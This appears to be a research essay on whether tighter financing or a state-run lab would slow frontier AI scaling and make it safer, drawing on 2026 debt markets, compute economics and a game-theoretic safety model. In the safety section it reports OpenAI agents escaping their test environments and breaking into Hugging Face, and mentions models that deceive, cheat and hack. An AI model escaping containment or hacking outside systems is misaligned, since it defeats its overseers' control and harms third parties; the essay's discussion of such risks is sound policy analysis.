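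Merging American labs could either ease or intensify the rivalry with China. Forethought reasons that a country with a larger lead can spend more time on safety without falling behind. If American labs would reach some dangerous level of capability in 24 months and Chinese labs in 30, the Americans could pause for up to six months and still be first. If a merger lets them get there in 20 months, the possible pause grows to ten. But if China responds by merging its own labs and gets there in 24 months, the pause shrinks to four, and both countries reach the dangerous level sooner than they would have without the mergers.

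The merged American project might also be slower than its supporters hope, because of bureaucracy, less innovation or Chinese efforts to obstruct it, such as a blockade of Taiwan. Even a large lead would not help if the government refused to use it. Forethought notes that pausing at the crucial moment might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China. Its best guess is that a merger would intensify the race between the two countries, though it is very uncertain about its overall conclusions. The note contains no data on how governments have behaved in such a race.

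Private American labs already compete with Chinese developers, but a state lab would probably be under more pressure from this rivalry. A private lab that falls behind a Chinese one may lose customers but can still run a profitable business in second place, whereas a state lab founded to come first would have failed if it came second.

### Comparing the pressures

It is hard to say whether these pressures are stronger than the need for revenue. The studies of injuries and airlines estimated how much a company's finances mattered, but the investigations of Challenger and Columbia made no such estimate for deadlines. They also started from accidents, and government programmes that hurried without having one are rarely investigated, so it is easy to overrate the importance of haste.

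The remaining pressures probably depend on how the government sets up the lab. If the lab had to win its budget each year by meeting promised dates, the pressure might be about as strong as in a private company, since it would work in much the same way. A lab with several years of guaranteed funding, no promised dates and safety staff who are not responsible for the schedule would probably be under less pressure than a private one. The relief argument is most convincing for this kind of lab.

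In a lab founded to beat China, the pressure to win could well be stronger than a private lab's need for revenue, at least when the race looks close. A private lab can estimate how much revenue it would lose from a month's delay and decide to accept the loss. Officials who believe that losing the race would endanger the country may think no delay is worth the risk. They could also shield the lab from outside inspection on grounds of national security. The Manhattan Project set its own radiation standards, and no public regulator reviewed its plants.

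Testing records could help show, before an accident happens, whether political pressure has replaced commercial pressure in a state lab. For each model, a lab could record how many days of testing its safety staff asked for and how many they got. If a state lab's tests became shorter just before budget hearings or after a Chinese release, that would be evidence of political pressure. Researchers could compare the size of that change with any change at private labs before a funding round or a quarterly report. They could also count how often safety staff asked for a delay and got it.

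NASA already had figures of this kind before Columbia's last flight. Every month its managers told the agency's head how many days they had to spare before the Node 2 launch, and this often took up more than half of the briefing's slides. By December 2002 they had none left. They expected to miss the date by a month or two, but they kept it as their target.

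## Does the supply of capital limit how fast labs scale?

The premise of the brake argument is that private labs would scale faster if investors gave them more money. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly test this. Lenders became much warier of AI data centres, but shareholders paid a record sum for a small stake in Anthropic, and the hyperscalers planned to invest more than ever.

### Lenders pull back

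Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 and $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited by Mills (2026) in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects from economic reality*. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) reports a total of nearly $236 billion for January to May, or about $47 billion a month. If the two counts cover similar debt, June was unusually high and September was about half the January-to-May monthly average. Morgan Stanley still expected nearly $570 billion for the whole year, more than double the 2025 total.

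The drop in borrowing in September, together with higher interest rates, suggests that lenders pulled back. If companies had instead wanted to borrow less, lenders would have competed for fewer deals and rates should have fallen. But yields on some bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, rose above 15 percent in October. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at the current price if the borrower paid in full, so it gives an idea of what new borrowing would cost.

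Some banks were also nearing their limits on lending to the technology sector. In *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026), a lending executive at a large European bank says that the bank is approaching its limit. It did not want too much of its money in one industry, however sound each borrower was. This is a kind of credit rationing, though for a different reason than in Stiglitz and Weiss's model.

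By late October, the cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, SpaceX or Broadcom had reached levels more typical of companies with poor credit ratings, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities warned clients about these risks but did not predict an imminent credit crunch.

The lenders' worries were commercial, and none of the lenders Mills describes was holding back because the models might be dangerous. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period.

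### The neoclouds run short

Neoclouds suffered most because they borrow to buy chips and have few other resources. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter periods (Parekh 2026, *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*), so it still owes rent if its customers leave.

However, *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96 percent of CoreWeave's debt costs about 7 percent a year, not 15, because most of its contracted customers have top credit ratings. The 15 percent rate applies to its plain bonds, which pay for the next wave of data centres. On each $1 billion borrowed, the difference is $80 million a year. The squeeze therefore had little effect on CoreWeave's existing data centres and mainly threatened the ones it had not yet built.

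In December, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence cut their forecast of what neoclouds will invest between 2027 and 2030 by about 40 percent, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026) on the Chinese site 中财网. They still expected spending to grow by about 40 percent in 2027, but by less than 10 percent in 2028. They attributed the cut to physical obstacles and worries about data-centre expansion as well as worse financing, so financing explains only part of it.

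If a neocloud went bankrupt, its chips would stay in use. Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. In many cases a richer company would presumably buy the equipment, perhaps cheaply. Minevich compares the boom to the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which outlived many of the companies that financed them. Neocloud failures could therefore slow the construction of new data centres without reducing the compute that labs already use.

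### OpenAI and its builders

OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing commitments of about $11 billion. The gap between the original target and the commitments was about $19 billion, more than half of what the company spent in 2025.

More investors might have bought OpenAI shares at a much lower price, but OpenAI may have preferred to raise less or to try again later. It had reached its financing limit, though an owner who cared only about speed could have raised more.

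The larger threat to OpenAI's growth may come from its suppliers. OpenAI had no debt of its own in June, because other companies borrow to build its data centres. One of them, SB Energy, has not finished any data centres and needs $174 billion to deliver what it has promised, mostly to OpenAI. Its plan to sell shares to the public is on hold, according to Parekh.

Oracle is building for OpenAI too. Fortune (2026) cites the technology writer Ed Zitron, who counts nearly $130 billion of debt at Oracle and $260 billion of commitments to lease data centres not yet in use. Investors have already marked down some of the $18 billion of loans for one of Oracle's campuses. If suppliers like these cannot raise money, OpenAI will not get the compute it has ordered, even if it can afford the rent.

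A guarantee can keep such projects going. Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion of lease payments for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, and it has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. Unlike an ordinary lender, a chip maker has an added reason to do this because it earns money when its customers buy more chips. But Nvidia's own position has weakened, and by mid-November its market value had fallen by nearly $2 trillion, or over 30 percent, from its October record.

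### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic had no trouble raising capital. It raised $81.3 billion in a share sale, and its shares began trading on 19 November. That was about three and a half times what all AI-related borrowers had raised in September. Because the company was valued at $1.5 trillion, it gave up only about 5.4 percent of its shares. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) noted that investors also feared an AI bubble.

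Shareholders and lenders can reasonably view the same industry differently, since only shareholders gain more when a company does better than expected. Anthropic also had better accounts than most. In the third quarter, it took in more cash than it spent, including on equipment.

Part of Anthropic's growth depends on companies that lenders distrust. In 2026 it committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to another, Lambda (Gibson, 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*). Together, these are about a tenth of Anthropic's total compute commitments, which Mowshowitz estimated at roughly $800 billion. In August, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running, out of nearly 500,000 planned. Anthropic can leave the Nscale deal if a large project in West Virginia is delayed, which would save it money, but it would then have to look for chips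 elsewhere.

### The hyperscalers and their own cash

The hyperscalers have far more money than any lab. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined investment of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, with a projection of over $800 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, so even they now need some outside money. The largest companies still planned to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027.

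Investors disliked these plans. Share prices fell sharply when the companies announced them, and the rating agency S&P Global changed its outlook on Meta's credit to negative. In July, 赵's *AI债务泡沫要破了？* had quoted a Goldman Sachs bond trader's estimate that $25 billion of new AI-related bonds was now enough to strain the market, where it had once taken more than $75 billion. But investors' displeasure did not make the companies cut their spending. The oil companies Jensen studied similarly kept exploring while their share prices fell, because they could pay for the exploration themselves.

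Meta treated the shortage of capital as a reason to raise money early. It planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares, although it had enough money for its current needs. A committee of its board thought it wise to act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". Raising money early does not oblige Meta to buy chips early, but it makes Meta's later spending depend less on what investors think at the time.

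When strong companies borrow more, less capital may be left for weak ones. Mills reports that a third of AI investment now comes from debt. At that share, $800 billion of investment a year would require about $22 billion of borrowing a month, nearly as much as the whole industry borrowed in September. Strong companies were still able to borrow, and by 2 November SpaceX had closed a $40 billion debt financing and Microsoft had raised $25 billion. Analysts at Bank of America thought capital was ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects that a supplier guarantees.

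The squeeze therefore limited the neoclouds and probably OpenAI, while Google, Microsoft and Anthropic could carry on much as before. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its neocloud forecast by an average of about $129 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what the hyperscalers alone plan to spend in 2027. It lowered its forecast by only 11 percent for Microsoft and 2 percent for Amazon. If some leading labs can still pay for larger models, a shortage of money at another lab does little to slow progress in the most capable models.

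### Chips, electricity and local opposition

More money speeds up scaling only if money is the tightest limit. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $41 billion. Suppose a developer has $164 billion, enough for four gigawatts, but can get chips for only three gigawatts and electricity for only two. It builds two gigawatts and leaves half its money unspent. If lenders took back a quarter of the money, construction would not slow. If they took back 60 percent, the developer could afford only 1.6 gigawatts, and money would become the tightest limit.

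Several data-centre suppliers think that money is now scarcer than hardware for some customers. Ma quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, saying that demand from neoclouds was "off the charts" but capital was scarce. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI. Both would rather blame a lack of money than a lack of customers. But neither had an obvious reason to play down a chip shortage, which would have helped them charge more.

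Shortages of chips and materials were a problem for the hyperscalers before money was. A company can't use an AI processor until it also has memory chips, a building and a power supply.

Electricity may be the hardest of these to get. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes projects in the United States and Europe that are waiting for grid connections. Microsoft pulled out as the main customer of an Nscale data centre in Essex, England, where the grid is unlikely to deliver power until the 2030s. Regulators in parts of the United States now refuse to connect projects that do not supply their own power.

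Local opposition also limits how fast labs can scale. More than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Financial Times research cited by Parekh. At least 47 large data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked that year. The research firm Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of planned American capacity credible. Developers often announce more than they expect to build, so not all of the remaining 65 percent counts as lost capacity.

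Developers can pay to get around some of these limits. Some are planning their own gas-fired power stations rather than wait for the grid. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment and only $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. If private generation doubled the cost of the power infrastructure, the whole campus would cost about 5 percent more. A company or a state lab with $5.6 billion of chips waiting for electricity would gladly pay that.

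Delays in getting power also make lenders more cautious, because a data centre with no grid connection earns nothing while its owner pays interest. Physical shortages may therefore have caused some of the autumn's financial trouble, and a government that replaced the lenders would still face those shortages.

Kornai distinguished between organisations that run out of money and those that run out of physical inputs. The neoclouds were running out of money, like ordinary private firms, while the hyperscalers were often running out of chips, sites and electricity, like the socialist firms he described. Replacing a neocloud's lenders with a state treasury could therefore make a large difference to how much it builds, but giving Google access to the same treasury might change little.

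A government could still use its legal powers to speed up scaling. It might put its own lab's orders for chips and turbines ahead of everyone else's, as the congressional commission's DX rating would have done for private companies, or build on federal land, where a town council has less say. A state lab could then scale faster than a private one with the same budget. That would be another reason to worry about a state lab, but one unrelated to investors.

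### How much delay a shortage of money could cause

Spending is only one of the things that make models more capable. Hardware improves, so each dollar buys more compute, and researchers find training methods that get more out of the same compute. Effective compute combines all three into one measure, the amount of compute a lab would have needed to get the same result with the methods of an earlier year.

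Suppose a lab multiplies its spending by 2.5 each year, while hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 and methods by a factor of 3. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 × 1.4 × 3, or 10.5, each year, and a thousandfold gain takes 2.9 years. If investors stop further growth in spending, effective compute grows by a factor of only 1.4 × 3, or 4.2, each year, and the same gain takes 4.8 years, nearly two years longer.

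Finance matters less when methods improve faster. If methods improve tenfold each year, a thousandfold gain takes 1.9 years with growing spending and 2.6 years without that growth, a delay of eight months. The table also covers slower progress and other changes in spending.

| Spending each year | Years to a thousandfold gain if methods improve 1.9 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
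|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5 times | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Grows by 25 percent | 5.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Stays the same | 7.1 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Falls by 30 percent | 11.1 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

The slowest rate in the table comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. The experiment left out labs' secret methods and data, and any training after the first stage, so the true rate at a frontier lab was probably higher.

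The second row is close to the hyperscalers' plans for 2027, which are about a quarter above their 2026 spending. These plans suggest that spending may already be growing more slowly than 2.5 times a year, although they are not a lab's training budget. The bottom row represents a bust. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing" and a long slump in investment. A 30 percent annual fall in spending would almost exactly cancel the gains from better hardware, so nearly all further progress would have to come from methods.

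Compute would keep growing for a while even if investment in new data centres stopped growing. The hyperscalers' investment is about $400 billion for 2025, $800 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027, or $2.2 trillion in total. If they invested another $1 trillion in 2028, the same as in 2027, the total would rise by 45 percent, and most of the older equipment would still be running. A lab could also move chips from serving customers to training. So a financing squeeze would take time to bring a lab down to the third row of the table.

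### Better methods need compute too

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and most ideas fail. A lab with less money can run fewer tests, so its methods improve more slowly. The table omits this effect and assumes the same rate of improvement at every level of spending.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe this:

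progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a lab loses half its research compute but keeps the same labour, its methods improve at 73 percent of their former pace. It would need about 76 percent more labour to make up for the loss. Labour here includes the work of AI systems as well as people, so AI could supply some of the increase, but running AI researchers also takes compute.

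This lengthens the delay that a financing limit causes. Suppose a lab with flat spending has, on average, half the research compute it would otherwise have. Methods that would have improved tenfold each year now improve 5.4-fold, and the thousandfold gain takes 3.4 years instead of 2.6. The total delay is about a year and a half, compared with eight months in the table. If methods would have improved threefold each year, the delay grows from nearly two years to about three.

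How far labour can replace compute is disputed. Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that AI had caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

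Tadepalli thinks METR's estimate overstates AI's contribution. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to buy more research compute. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues instead that compute is not a strict bottleneck, though it could become one later, because extra labour has already made research about twice as fast without compute getting in the way. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, so a lab that could not afford such runs would never discover them.

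If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic bought part of the speed-up that appears to come from AI, and a lab short of money could not repeat that part. If Davidson is right, investors have less influence over the pace, at least for now. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic is already progressing at least twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much to research. Further acceleration of this kind would move labs towards the right-hand column of the table, where money matters least.

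### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's records offer a rough check on how closely progress follows spending. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss of models going back to 2022, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code.

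In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 of these models. The loss for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Investment in data centres grew enormously in that time, so a shortage of money was probably not the main constraint on OpenAI's pretraining.

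*gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for OpenAI's sudden progress in early 2026. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it gained the benefits of two years of research at once and could also use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. On this account, AI doing research contributed little to the progress, but money that investors had provided some time before was necessary.

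The acceleration may also be partly a measurement error. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Two broader indexes of AI capability do not show the same break in early 2026, as the Swedish site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

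Loss also misses a good deal of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A lab that could not afford a larger pretraining run might therefore still improve its models through reinforcement learning, although that takes compute too.

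OpenAI's figures end too early to show any effect of the squeeze. Its November models ran on chips paid for well before September. A data centre that lost its financing that autumn would often not have opened until 2027 or 2028 anyway, so any slowdown from the missing compute would appear only in models from those years.

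## Would slower scaling make AI development safer?

A shortage of money could delay AI progress by months or a few years. The brake argument works only if that delay also makes AI safer, which depends on what researchers, governments and the labs do with the extra time, and on how the shortage affects safety work.

### What people could do with more time

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, gives the basic case for slowing down. At each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the next stage's systems will be safe. If those systems arrive before that work is finished, the safeguards will be missing when people need them most. AI can do some of the safety research, which reduces the time needed but doesn't eliminate it.

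Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the case for slowing down has become much stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time had little ability to deceive, cheat or hack, so researchers could learn little about those dangers by studying them. Current models can do all three. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, investors who withhold money today could do much more for safety than they could have in 2023.

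Many people who build AI systems want at least the possibility of a delay. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

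Going more slowly might not delay progress much. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. If more careful work would have prevented these setbacks, OpenAI might have reached the same capabilities at about the same time with less harm.

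People who want a slowdown disagree about how long it should last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. A long financing squeeze could provide most of the time needed if Amodei's estimate is right, but it would provide only a small part if Lifland's is.

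### Low risk because of limited capabilities

Some of the best evidence that slower scaling would help comes from outside reviews of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's previous report rated it "very low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the report's risk rating was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

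If people are safe mainly because models cannot yet do great harm, each gain in capability removes some of that safety. Better safeguards have to replace it, and slower scaling gives developers more time to build them. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, however. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

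A second review suggests that this protection may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessment is limited because capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

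### Jumps after a pause

One objection to slowing down is that chips and ideas would accumulate, leading to a sudden jump in progress later. In the earlier example, a lab's effective compute normally grows by a factor of 10.5 a year. If the lab stops training for a year but keeps buying chips and improving its methods, its next model could have 110 times the effective compute of its last one. Safety researchers would not have been able to study an intermediate model first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position.

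A shortage of money leads to a smaller sudden jump in compute than a ban on training does, because a lab that can't pay for chips can't stockpile them. If the lab's spending stays flat for one year and returns to its old path the next, spending has to grow 6.25-fold in the second year, and effective compute grows by a factor of about 26. That is still a large jump, but chip makers would struggle to supply so many chips at once, and the lab would have trained some models during the year of flat spending. Research ideas can still accumulate before a lab is able to use them. When OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems in early 2026, it seems to have gained the benefit of two years of research at once.

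### Cuts to safety work

A lab that is short of money might dismiss its safety researchers first. This is a serious concern because factories and mines tended to have more injuries when they ran short of cash.

Whether the lab still does enough safety work depends on how long the shortage of money delays its next model. Suppose the lab has 100 safety researchers and normally releases a new generation every 12 months. If the shortage stretches this to 18 months, the lab could lose a third of those researchers and still do as much safety work per generation. If it lost half, it would do 75 person-years of safety work per generation instead of 100.

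Academics and regulators outside the lab would also get the extra six months, and the lab's cuts would not affect them directly. But a lab close to bankruptcy may be tempted to release a model before finishing its tests, which would leave everyone with less time.

### Careful labs and careless ones

Investors decide which labs to fund by their business prospects. If they abandon a careful lab, a careless one may take the lead.

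Anthropic uses a similar argument to justify staying at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that critics have attacked the company for saying "you can't do safety from second place". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how a leading lab can improve the others. When recruits turn down a rival because they prefer one of Anthropic's safety practices, the rival becomes more interested in that practice. Amodei accepts that this also works for a lab in second place, though less strongly, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

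How hard the funding squeeze of late 2026 hit a lab did not depend on how careful the lab was. Anthropic and OpenAI had received the same grade in the 2025 safety index, but only OpenAI had trouble raising as much as it wanted. Meta had received a much worse grade and could still fund whatever it wanted.

People also disagree about which labs are careful. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for its $500 billion of compute deals and for abandoning its promise to pause even if other labs did not. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. Someone who finds Amodei's list more convincing than Calvin's will worry more about Anthropic losing its funding.

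### Rivals abroad

Chinese labs may not slow down if American ones do. China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), so it seems unlikely to slow down just because American companies ask.

Parrack thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind China, because it has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. It could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with part of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese developers could steal or distil (train their own models to imitate)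 would be less capable.

Parrack's argument works for a slowdown in which American labs keep their chips but use fewer of them to improve their models, but less well for a shortage of money, which would stop the labs from buying chips. If American compute stayed flat while China's doubled, a nine-to-one American advantage would shrink to 4.5 to one. Lifland expects that the slowdown needed would be far longer than the American lead and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

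### A model in which compute becomes dearer

Expensive capital makes compute more expensive for a lab that has to raise money to buy it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of how the price of compute affects safety when labs compete. Each lab decides how much compute to buy and how to divide it between making its system perform better and making it safer:

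performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ determines how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe.

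Safety in this model means the odds that a lab does not cause a disaster. A safety level of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance that the lab does not cause one. If two labs each have a safety level of 9 and their risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. In another version of the model, only the lab that wins the race can cause a disaster.

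A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all the labs. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every lab suffers a loss. Putting more compute into performance improves a lab's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own choice.

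They found that when the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a lab halves both its safety compute and its performance compute. Less safety work makes its system more dangerous, while lower performance makes it easier to control. The second effect is larger when θ is greater than α/β.

For an invented example, suppose two identical labs have α and β of 0.5, so that dearer compute helps if θ is above 1. A disaster costs each lab as much as the prize is worth. With the other constants set so that the chance of disaster starts at 10 percent, solving the equations for a doubling of the price gives these results:

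| Effect of doubling the price of compute | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute each lab uses for safety | falls 45% | falls 55% |
| Compute each lab uses for performance | falls 52% | falls 41% |
| Chance of disaster | rises from 10% to 11.1% | falls from 10% to 8.9% |

When θ is 2, the labs cut their safety compute more deeply than their performance compute, but the chance of disaster still falls because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. Slower scaling can therefore still reduce risk when labs cut safety work. In both cases, though, the effect is modest for a doubling of the price.

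There is little evidence on θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size in much the same way as models trained to be helpful, which suggests that cheaper compute could sometimes make AI safer. METR's view that Anthropic's models were low-risk mainly because of their limited capabilities suggests a higher θ. Neither the study nor METR's assessment measures θ for catastrophic risks.

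### A large subsidy for one lab

In the same model, a government can make a disaster almost impossible by giving one lab cheap enough compute. Because the other labs then have almost no chance of winning, the subsidised lab no longer needs to put most of its effort into staying ahead and can use its compute to become very safe. This supports the relief argument, because a state lab with a huge budget could be in the same position.

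Unless θ is low, a small compute subsidy for one lab instead raises the chance of disaster, because the lab builds a more capable system while its rivals are still in the race. A government could therefore make AI development more dangerous by giving its own lab a moderate advantage over private companies, even though a much larger advantage would make it safer.

Jensen and colleagues warn that the result for large subsidies depends on a fixed prize. In the model, a lab gains from beating its rivals but not from any further performance. A government that wanted more capable AI for its army or economy would still have a reason to keep scaling after every rival had dropped out. A rival government might also subsidise its own lab just as generously. Compute would then be cheap for both labs, and the chance of disaster would rise if θ were greater than α/β.

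Subsidising the more careful lab is not always best either. In the version of the model where only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more careful lab is better than helping its rival if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two labs' beliefs are closer together, helping the careful one can be worse, because the other may cut corners to keep up. This makes it harder to predict what happens when investors abandon a careful lab.

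The model omits some of what matters most to this question. Each lab chooses only once, so there is no later period in which researchers could learn more or governments could pass laws. Labs cannot enter the race or drop out completely, so the model can't represent bankruptcy. Compute is the only thing labs buy. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by solving many examples and did not prove them for every case.

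### Slowing down on purpose

When labs or governments choose to slow down, they can focus the slowdown on the most dangerous work. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026. They did not have to slow their safety research or stop serving customers.

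*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes requiring labs to limit the share of their compute they spend on making models more capable. Labs would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one illustration, the share spent on improving capabilities falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, while the share for research that does not improve capabilities grows from 4 percent to 11 percent. Most of the remaining compute goes to customers. By contrast, a lab that lost its investors would have less compute overall and could choose which uses to cut.

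Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year. They think this would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to agree on something more durable. Their plan could also allow a sudden jump, because labs would keep their chips. In their illustration, a lab that went back to its old allocation could more than triple its compute for capabilities overnight.

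People can also plan around a chosen slowdown. A two-year study is worth starting if the law guarantees two years before the next large step, but not if investors might return in six months. A regulator could also tie the length of the slowdown to test results, whereas investors tie it to expected profits, which a dangerous new capability may raise.

However, a deliberate slowdown is still mostly a proposal. Amodei wants laws that include speed limits on AI improving itself, but rejects a pause. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Leicht complains that no one knows what pacing AI would mean in practice. Regulators could also misdirect a slowdown because, as Cotra notes, researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A shortage of money is a clumsy way to slow AI, but it requires no agreement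 on a law or a test.

### If investment collapses

Writing about an AI crash has often focused more on the economy than on safety. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* reports a Bank of England warning about a "sudden correction" in the value of technology companies. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) describes what ordinary savers could lose. About 62 percent of Americans in a 2025 survey owned shares, and the 20 largest companies made up 52 percent of the S&P 500's value.

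These losses could affect safety through politics. AI companies in financial trouble would have less money for lobbying, and angry savers might support stricter rules. But a government facing a recession might avoid any rule that could push share prices lower. The outcome is hard to predict and might depend on whether voters blamed the companies or wanted their savings back.

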